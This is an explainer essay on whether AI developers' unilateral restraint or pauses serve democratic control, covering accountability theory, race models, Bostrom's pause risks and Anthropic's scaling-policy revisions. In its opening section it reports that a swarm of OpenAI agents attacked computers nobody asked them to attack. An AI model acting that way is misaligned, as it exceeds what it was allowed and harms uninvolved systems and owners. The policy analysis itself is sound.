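# Democratic control of powerful AI and the risks of restraint by one actor alone

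## What is the conflict between restraint and democratic control of AI?

A handful of companies train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and several of the people who run them say the technology could end in catastrophe. One response is restraint, in which a company or country builds less than it could, builds more slowly, or doesn't release a finished system. Another is democratic control, in which the public, through elected institutions, decides what developers may build and holds them accountable. Many people who worry about AI want both, and the two are often compatible. They conflict when a company holds back on its own judgement, because it is making a choice for everyone that nobody elected it to make. It may also lose its position to a rival that is less careful or harder for voters to influence. An elected legislature has the authority to bind every company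 in its country, but it works slowly and its laws mostly don't apply abroad.

Powerful AI, which some writers call transformative AI, is AI that can do most skilled mental work or shift the balance of military or economic power. A model is a trained AI system, and a frontier developer is a company or state body that trains the most capable models of its time. A developer's lead is how long a rival would need to match its current capability.

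In late 2026 the leading AI developers are mostly American, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the front. Chinese developers are some months behind, according to an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Restraint became an urgent question that year for two reasons, which Amodei set out in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, progress had sped up since the summer, mainly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack.

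### Accountability, and permission beforehand

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is the body the actor must answer to, such as a parliament, court or audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union's institutions, but his definition also applies fairly easily to companies.

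For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates answering to a forum from merely volunteering information. Besides fines, a minister may have to resign, an official may lose their reputation, or the forum may use a veto to block or amend a decision. Another body can also impose the consequences. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone can still report to a parliament that can.

A developer that publishes a long report on the dangers of its newest model is being transparent, but Bovens is explicit that transparency is not enough, because no particular body has to read the report and question the people who wrote it. The developer would come closer to accountability by admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this. Bovens counts obligations that an actor takes on voluntarily,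 and embedded evaluators can ask difficult questions. But unless another body can act on a bad finding, the company risks little more than embarrassment.

Accountability is democratic only if the forum itself answers to the public. Bovens describes a chain in which voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate it to ministers, who delegate it to officials, and each of them must explain their actions to those who delegated the power. Companies already answer to other forums. In one arrangement that *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) considers, customers are the forum and punish a developer by refusing to deal with it. This may discipline a company that sells a bad product, but it does little for a hospital that suffers an AI-run cyberattack and never bought anything from the company whose model carried it out.

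Bovens acknowledges that accountability, as he defines it, is retrospective, with actors explaining themselves after the fact. That does little to help where the harm could be irreversible, so democratic control of AI also needs authorisation, meaning that the public or its representatives give permission first. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin pairs the two concepts in her account of representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises her account, in which authorisation is the process by which a representative gains power, and accountability is the ability of constituents to punish the representative for using it badly. Elections provide both for politicians, but no comparable procedure exists for the heads of AI companies. Abdul El-Sayed, whom Michigan elected to the US Senate in November 2026, has proposed one for the companies' products,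 in which an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration would evaluate frontier models before release.

### Whose limit, and on what condition

Restraint can be a pause, which stops some training or deployment for a time, or pacing, which slows the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Democratic control depends less on which form restraint takes than on who sets the limit and who can lift it.

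A company can restrain itself by policy. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It also barred the use of any new model that advances the frontier in work on later models for 14 days, except for safety research. Amodei describes such measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so Anthropic may extend or drop them as it sees fit.

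A legislature can restrain companies by law. Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. A company could not quietly drop that rule when it became expensive, and the rule would also apply to competitors that would never have adopted it voluntarily.

Limits also differ in how far they depend on rivals. Unilateral restraint is a limit that one company or country places on itself whatever others do, such as Anthropic's six-week delay. A conditional commitment binds only if rivals meet a stated condition, as when a company promises to stop training once its closest competitors have stopped. Agreed restraint is a limit that several parties accept together. One example is the accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with President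 Trump in September 2026, although it is voluntary and mainly covers internal and external auditing, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

These distinctions overlap, which causes much confusion. For example, a US law that slowed every American developer would solve the coordination problem among those companies, but from China's perspective it would still be unilateral restraint by the United States.

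### How restraint can backfire

Displacement occurs when development, customers, talent or leadership move from an actor that restrains itself to one that does not. It can undo the benefits of restraint in three ways.

1. A less careful developer takes the lead. Anthropic gives this as a reason for its own existence, in a passage that Lawfare quotes: if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to others.
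2. A less accountable state takes the lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause partly because democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".
3. Another supplier does what the first one refused. A defence ministry that meets a refusal from one AI company can take the same request to the next, a possibility that hung over the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026.

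The remedies are different in each case. A domestic law can deal with a careless competitor in the same country because it binds both companies. It cannot bind a foreign government, so the remaining options are negotiation or measures that slow the other side down, such as export controls on chips. When one supplier refuses a contract and another takes it, the refusal may not change anyone's lead. It changes only who does the work, unless enough suppliers refuse or a law forbids the work itself.

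Anyone who argues from displacement has to show that another actor was able and willing to take the vacant place, and that the result was worse than if the first actor had carried on. Restraint can also spread. Amodei claims that it does, and calls this a "race to the top". He says recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He is an interested party, and his essay gives no figures to support the claim. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), grants that the effect is real and usually good, but suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also objects that a company racing to set the best example is still racing. Amodei concedes part of this, saying that a company does more to improve others'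 practices when it leads, and that its being ahead speeds up the whole field.

### Why a careful company does not settle the matter

If the danger is that someone worse takes over, the obvious answer is to leave frontier AI development to whoever is most careful. This idea has a respectable theory behind it. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, whose work is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes between getting good conduct from a representative by watching and punishing them and getting it by picking someone who already wants the right things. Picking well is sometimes easier and more reliable.

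The theory, though, requires someone to choose the representative. Voters can choose and replace their representatives, but they did not choose Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and they have no procedure for replacing one of them if its judgement turns out to be poor. Even in Mansbridge's model, the chosen person still owes an explanation, and some threat of punishment remains in the background.

*Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a willingness to behave openly and responsibly, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which a forum can call the actor to account. A company can have plenty of the virtue and hardly any of the mechanism, as Anthropic's delay illustrates. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if progress on security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) does not satisfy Anthropic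 by January. That may well be the right test, but Anthropic set it and will also judge whether it has been met.

A careful company's incentives can also change. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. Its managers now answer to a larger body of shareholders, whose interest in a delay differs from the public's. Amodei had argued in a January essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that AI is such a "glittering prize" that any restraint on it is very hard to impose. He also says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

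In the company's defence, elected institutions have not obviously done better. Trump has encouraged "self-policing", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI companies can regulate themselves, according to Reuters reporting cited in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). An AP-NORC poll that month found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". So a company that slows down may be closer to what the public wants than the elected government is. But a poll doesn't give a company authority to act for the public, and a company that slows down at its own discretion can speed up again within months.

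Giving the decision to a regulator still leaves the question of who controls the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, raised this objection to Amodei's proposals, as Freedom Bunker reported. He argued that the plan spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could shut it off, and that large incumbents would end up writing rules that keep others out. The worry is reasonable, and Bovens's chain suggests that addressing it would require a regulator that explains itself to a legislature and to courts that can overrule it, and a legislature that voters can remove. It is harder to say whether such a chain would hold against companies with this much money and expertise.

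### The main positions

Most of the argument is between four positions. The first is that democracies must stay ahead in AI because the leader shapes the rules for everyone else, as Anthropic argued in a 2026 paper on competition with China. The second is that a leader can safely slow down alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes this case for the United States, on the ground that Chinese companies are fast largely because they follow American ones. The third is that developers should restrain themselves only under limits that rivals share, so that caution does not become a competitive handicap, as OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) argues. The fourth is that elected bodies should decide, because private companies have no right to choose which risks the public bears, whatever they choose. A former Unesco official argued this in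 The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally* (2026).

Few people hold only one of these positions. Amodei has delayed his own company's model, asked Congress for binding law, called for talks with China, and insisted that the United States keep its advantage in chips. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, because Amodei's stated objections combine a worry about who builds powerful AI first with a belief that AI can be built safely. Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, think the American call to slow down and the American refusal to stop both serve to contain China.

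People disagree partly about facts, such as how large the lead is, whether rivals would reciprocate restraint, and how fast a legislature can move. They also disagree because they have different dangers in mind. If powerful AI is likely to escape human control no matter who builds it, then who leads matters little and almost any delay helps. But who owns it matters a great deal if it will reliably do what its owners want, and a delay that changes the owner could then be a disaster. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is worried about loss of control when he compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) to Russian roulette. Anthropic's paper on China is mostly about who will own powerful AI.

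## When does one actor's restraint make the outcome worse?

Suppose two developers are racing to build powerful AI, and one of them is more careful than the other. Let p be the probability that the careful developer gets there first, and r the probability that it then causes a disaster. Let s be the probability that the rival causes a disaster if the rival gets there first. The overall chance of disaster is pr + (1 − p)s, which can be rearranged as

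s − p(s − r).

This is the rival's risk, minus the benefit of sometimes having the careful developer win instead.

Now suppose the careful developer restrains itself, which changes its chance of leading to p′ and its own risk to r′. If the rival's risk stays at s, the chance of disaster becomes s − p′(s − r′). So restraint helps only if

p′(s − r′) > p(s − r).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p = 0.6, r = 0.10 and s = 0.20, and that restraint halves the careful developer's risk to r′ = 0.05. Without restraint, the chance of disaster is 14%. The left side of the inequality is 0.15p′ and the right side is 0.06, so restraint lowers the chance of disaster as long as p′ stays above 0.4. If the developer's chance of leading falls to 50%, the chance of disaster falls to 12.5%. If it falls to 30%, the chance of disaster rises to 15.5%.

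The result depends heavily on how dangerous the rival is. The table keeps the other numbers the same and varies s.

| Rival's risk (s) | Chance of disaster without restraint | Restraint pays if p′ stays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 0 |
| 0.12 | 10.8% | 0.17 |
| 0.20 | 14% | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 22% | 0.51 |
| 0.80 | 38% | 0.56 |

If the rival is very dangerous, restraint improves the outcome only if it reduces the careful developer's chance of leading by a small amount. In the top row, the "careful" developer is no safer than its rival, so its lead doesn't make anyone safer. Any restraint that makes it safer is then worthwhile, as long as it keeps some chance of winning. If the rival is safer, with s = 0.08, restraint helps even if the developer drops out of the race.

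So the displacement argument needs s to be well above r. Anthropic relies on this assumption when it argues for staying at the frontier. But any developer can believe it is safer than its rivals, and two rivals who both believe this can't both be right. The argument is strongest against restraint that does nothing for safety, because if r′ equals r and the rival is more dangerous, any loss of the developer's lead makes the outcome worse.

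This analysis makes the big assumption that the rival's risk, s, stays fixed. Suppose the careful developer's chance of leading falls to 30%, but the rival relaxes and its risk drops from 0.20 to 0.15. The chance of disaster is then 12%, so restraint has helped even though the developer is less likely to lead. If the developer instead keeps a 50% chance of leading but the rival sees an opportunity and hurries, raising its risk to 0.25, restraint makes the outcome worse, with a 15% chance of disaster.

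### How rivals respond in models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing AI teams would choose. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the winner's safety level, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. When µ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

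A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning, by an amount that shrinks as µ grows, but it also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when the safety level is µ/(en), or 1 if 1 is smaller. More teams and more enmity therefore both reduce safety.

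Once teams know their own capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and the remaining question is how much safety it gives up to do so. Setting µ = 2 in the model gives these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
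| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Teams that lack this information all take the same moderate precautions, whereas a team that discovers a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions sharply. However, when µ and enmity are both low, making everyone's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams take risks and the best of many teams is rarely weak.

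The case where all actors know each other's capabilities is the most relevant to restraint. In that case, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3, enmity is 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The rival could win only by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.3, which would be worth about 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so the rival has no reason to undercut. At a safety level of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40%.

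Armstrong and colleagues calculate only the equilibria, but their payoffs can be used to work out what happens if the leader insists on more safety than this. If the leader chooses 0.8, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.5. The rival values that more than the 0.4 it would get from the leader's success, so it wins the race and the chance of disaster rises to 50%. This is the backfire that opponents of unilateral restraint fear. But if the leader insists on total safety, the chance of disaster falls to 30%, because the rival cuts safety only as much as it must to win, and a level of about 0.7 is enough to beat such a cautious leader.

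In a race between two teams, slightly too much restraint by the leader can lead to a worse outcome than far too much. I wouldn't base policy on this result. If a third team is close behind the second, those two will race each other and cut back on safety whatever the former leader does. Real developers also decide how much restraint to show repeatedly over several years, and safety work doesn't always slow them down.

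*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. If the competitors are only moderately adversarial, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. This suggests that a leader could safely give up some of its lead but would be unwise to give up all of it. The result doesn't extend to highly adversarial competitors, which the paper treats as a contrasting case.

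### A race in the laboratory

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people recruited online played companies racing for technological supremacy. The main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in the round. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. The player who had gone further won a prize worth £2, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

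The data didn't support the researchers' main hypotheses, which they had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%. Both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time after the first round, compared with 64% for a 10% group that the researchers added later. Players' appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices either.

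The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis and is fragile. In the most favourable version, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter when both players had just chosen Safe (p = 0.048). Without a control for the player's first choice, the effect is not statistically significant (p = 0.113). In the simpler models, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though that result isn't significant at the 5% level either.

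The rival's last move was a better predictor. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the model, if the rival had just chosen it. Even this result narrowly missed significance in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance (p = 0.057). Still, it is some evidence that s is not fixed and that one side's caution can make the other more cautious.

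A game like this can't show how a company or a government would behave. The players were individuals with a few pounds at stake and no regulators, shareholders or voters to answer to. They could see exactly how far ahead their rival was, and they couldn't propose a truce. An Unsafe player risked only their own winnings, whereas a reckless AI developer endangers everyone else. Every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment can't measure how much of the unsafe behaviour competition caused.

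### Spending the lead just before the danger

If a lead gives the leader time for safety work, the leader should use that time when the work is most productive. *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of a debate among people worried about AI risk when GPT-4 was the frontier model, describes a "surgical pause" based on this idea. The leader races ahead until just before AI becomes dangerous, then stops for slightly less time than its rival needs to catch up. If the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the ideal pause would last just under two years.

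The case for waiting is that alignment researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a system capable of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work). Researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, before the gains slow down. He advises moving quickly towards AGI and being ready to slow down before deploying it.

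An early pause also has a drawback, which the debaters called compute overhang. Chips keep improving while training is on hold, so when the pause ends, developers can make one large jump instead of several small ones, which would be easier to learn from. None of the debaters defended a simple, immediate six-month pause, even though many had signed an open letter asking for one.

The surgical pause is weak because it depends on how far ahead the leader is and when the danger starts, and the leader can't observe either. A developer that thinks it is a year ahead but is really four months ahead will finish a ten-month pause six months behind. If it misjudges when the danger starts, it may pause too late or use up its lead on a model that was never dangerous. *Pause For Thought* reports that supporters recommend being very conservative about both. But a leader that is cautious enough about both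 will pause early, in case the danger is near, and briefly, in case its lead is small, which is close to what the debaters had rejected.

Better information would help a leader time its pause, but in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, letting every team see how close the others are usually makes the race more dangerous. If a leader publishes evidence of its lead so that others will trust its pause, its rival also learns how far behind it is.

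Bostrom still finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, because it needs no regulator and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. The competitor might also be persuaded to stop, if the case for caution is strong enough by then. But he thinks there is little room for one now, because it is unclear who is ahead and any lead is a matter of months.

### Would slowing the leader slow the followers?

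If followers depend on copying the leader, as ChinaTalk argues Chinese companies do, a slowdown by the leader should slow them too, though they can keep copying its existing work until they catch up.

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader. It matches the leader's pace while it has something to copy, and works at half that pace once it doesn't. If the leader stops for a year, the follower spends six months catching up, then does three months' worth of new work in the remaining six. It finishes three months ahead. A rival that never depended on copying would finish six months ahead, so the follower's dependence on copying reduces the leader's loss but doesn't prevent it.

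This outcome is good for anyone who mainly wants more time for safety research, because the world's most advanced system has made only three months' progress in a year. It is much less reassuring for anyone who wants the careful developer, or a democracy, to reach powerful AI first. In this example, a pause of under six months would serve both aims, because the follower would still be behind when it ended.

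The effect of restraint also depends on what the leader stops doing. Followers can learn from published research, from staff they hire, and from training their own models on a released model's answers (distillation). If the leader pauses training but keeps selling its best model, followers can still distill it. Withholding the model while continuing to train gives followers less to copy, but the danger of building the next system remains.

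### When all but one hold back

The chance that someone builds a dangerous system also grows with the number of developers, even if each is likely to hold back. Suppose five developers each judge honestly and independently whether a dangerous system is safe enough to build, and each has a 90% chance of deciding to wait. The chance that all five wait is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is about a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. With ten developers, that chance rises to about 65%.

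When any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to the most optimistic member, who is quite likely to be the one who has made a mistake. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even if everyone is well-meaning and equally competent.

In the inequality at the start of this section, s should probably be higher than the risk posed by an average rival, because restraint gives the lead to a developer that looked at similar evidence and decided not to stop. *Pause For Thought* quotes a similar worry from Nora Belrose, who opposed pausing AI development. She expected the least safety-conscious researchers to move to laboratories in countries that hadn't paused, or to work for them remotely.

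Restraint by everyone else can still be useful, though. If four developers stop and the fifth is two years behind them, they gain up to two years, but they gain very little if it is only two months behind. The curse is also weaker when developers share evidence and take each other's caution seriously, because a developer that alone wants to proceed then has a reason to doubt its own judgement. That won't stop a developer that simply wants to win, but a rule binding all five would, if somebody could enforce it.

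### Fourteen ways a pause could go wrong

The inequality includes only disasters, but delay causes other harm too, which is central to Bostrom's argument. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, building it immediately would increase the average person's expected lifespan as long as the chance of killing everyone was below about 97%. In his fuller models, which allow for safety progress, it is often best to pause for months or a few years once the capability exists.

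These results count only the interests of people already alive. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will accept a much longer delay to avoid extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom says he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only people already alive, but thinks this standpoint is worth analysing as part of a larger view.

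His list of what could go wrong with a pause, or with campaigning for one, doesn't depend on that standpoint. Four of the 14 items are about rivalry:

- Development continues elsewhere, perhaps underground or in less cooperative states.
- An exemption for national security moves the work into the military, where there is less democratic oversight.
- Countries that agree to pause cheat, or accuse each other of cheating.
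- The campaign for a pause draws attention to how important AI is and intensifies the competition.

Two more of Bostrom's worries are about credibility. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again, and if nobody heeds the warnings and no catastrophe follows, people stop listening to those who gave them. Another worry is that badly designed rules replace real safety work with box-ticking. Bostrom also worries about compute overhang, a recession that makes people more hostile to each other, and a longer wait for advanced AI that could protect people from existing dangers. He fears that some campaigners will turn to extremism and that the industry will unite against safety researchers. His last two worries are that a control apparatus pushes the world towards totalitarianism and that a temporary pause never ends.

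I think it's fair to reply that several of these describe a pause that failed. If countries cheat or the work moves underground, the remedy may be better enforcement, and a botched pause doesn't prove that racing would have been safer. Overhang would also be smaller if the pause covered chips as well as training. But governments can only choose among pauses they could bring about, and Belrose objects that a realistic one would leave some countries out. Those countries would use the time to catch up, which would set a deadline for everyone else.

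David Manheim, who argued for regulation in the same debate, answered that imperfect treaties often do some good. He pointed to nuclear arms control and the bans on human cloning and ozone-damaging chemicals, none of which required a world tyranny. This argument is harder to make for AI if training keeps getting cheaper, because inspectors can find a giant data centre much more easily than a laptop. *Pause For Thought* treats world dictatorship as a silly worry because global treaties usually fail by going unsigned or not working.

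It takes the possibility of a permanent pause more seriously. Matthew Barnett, another participant, cited the ban on above-ground nuclear tests, which began as a temporary moratorium. He also cited nuclear power in the United States, where regulation became so strict that construction almost stopped for decades. Both are examples of restraint by governments rather than by a single company.

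## Why do AI companies tie their promises to pause to their rivals?

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a framework setting out when it would pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model gained a dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work). Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the central promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company couldn't meet the ASL its models required. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

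### How the exception grew

Even the first version of Anthropic's RSP had a narrow exception for rivals. Anthropic said it might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if AI could help to prevent an imminent global catastrophe caused by "a clearly bad actor" scaling recklessly. Williams and Freund quote the exception in a footnote to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

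Version 2 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, had a much wider exception. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic said it would also press the US government to regulate. The rival no longer had to be malicious, and catastrophe no longer had to be imminent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

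Anthropic dropped that language in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of future safeguards and could lower it if competitors did less. Under the new one, it starts lower and goes higher only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. The commitments it gave up were mostly about future ones, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its model weights.

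Exceptions for rivals were part of the original idea. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, helped develop such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes METR's advice at the time that developers could leave themselves room to continue if rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and all other ways of preventing it had failed. A company that used this exception would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky says he never saw such policies as a way to make responsible companies slow down alone.

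### Is it a collective action problem?

Anthropic's official reason for the change is a collective action problem, in which each party acting alone produces a worse result for everyone. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company argues that the danger to society depends on all the leading developers together. It makes the displacement argument that a lone pause would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and adds that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

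When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it gave three reasons why the old plan had stopped working. The first was that it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which Anthropic had hoped would persuade other companies and governments to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. Those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial produced ambiguous results. The second reason was that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards in the old policy. The research organisation RAND says its highest standard for protecting model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

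Karnofsky, giving his own views, believes that some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, and he doesn't see the race as a coordination problem. This matters because conditional promises work best among companies that would all like to slow down but don't dare to go first. If one company simply wants to win, the condition is never met and the others' promises never take effect.

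Karnofsky mainly objects that the old policy created bad incentives. The ASL-3 safeguards, aimed mostly at amateurs seeking chemical or biological weapons, were difficult but achievable, and he credits the policy with getting many Anthropic teams to work on them. The next levels seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the use of models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic therefore had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

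Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would work as a warning. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused during such a period would seem to be raising a false alarm. This is a good argument against pausing at the first sign of doubt, but a weaker one when there is strong evidence of high risk. Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause might one day be the best option, but he doesn't want to commit to one in advance.

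### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic now keeps one list of what it plans to do whatever its rivals do and another of what it recommends for the whole industry. The lists are similar for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, because Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections and also expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry.

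The lists differ for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even a state-backed team couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that its own staff, including its chief executive, couldn't do so and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious research projects on security, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour, improve its search for weaknesses and publish the findings with outside review. Anthropic could complete all of this work and still be unable to make the argument it recommends, and its plan wouldn't then require it to stop.

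Anthropic sets more detailed goals in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, but says they are not hard commitments. One goal, from February 2026, was to build an internal method of getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. The goal was specific and useful, and Anthropic had publicly admitted that it might fail. But Anthropic also chose the goal, designed the comparison and announced the result.

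### When rivals trigger a delay

Two of the three conditional commitments in Appendix A of the policy depend on whether a model is "highly capable". Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In July, Anthropic clarified that overall progress has to accelerate, so the threshold isn't met if AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere.

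| Scenario | What triggers it | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Rivals have strong safeguards | There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and delay as needed until it does |
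| A rival has one better safeguard | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Suppose Anthropic and a careless rival are both two months away from a highly capable model. Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, so the first commitment doesn't apply. The rival can't show that its model is safe, so the second doesn't either. Nothing in Appendix A would require Anthropic to delay, even though people worried about AI fear this kind of close race most. The commitments apply only when Anthropic could delay without giving a careless rival the lead.

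Uncertainty also favours continuing development. Anthropic needs clear evidence of its lead before the first commitment applies, but the commitment lapses as soon as the company stops believing the lead is significant. Companies keep their newest models secret, so clear evidence about a rival's progress will be rare. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information and will have to use its best judgement. Karnofsky presents the appendix as a signal of intentions and doesn't claim it solves the coordination problem.

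Anthropic itself judges whether each condition holds. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to protect the company's public mission. The trustees can ask for an outside review. Otherwise, Anthropic must obtain one only if a model is highly capable and the company has removed important information from the public version of its report.

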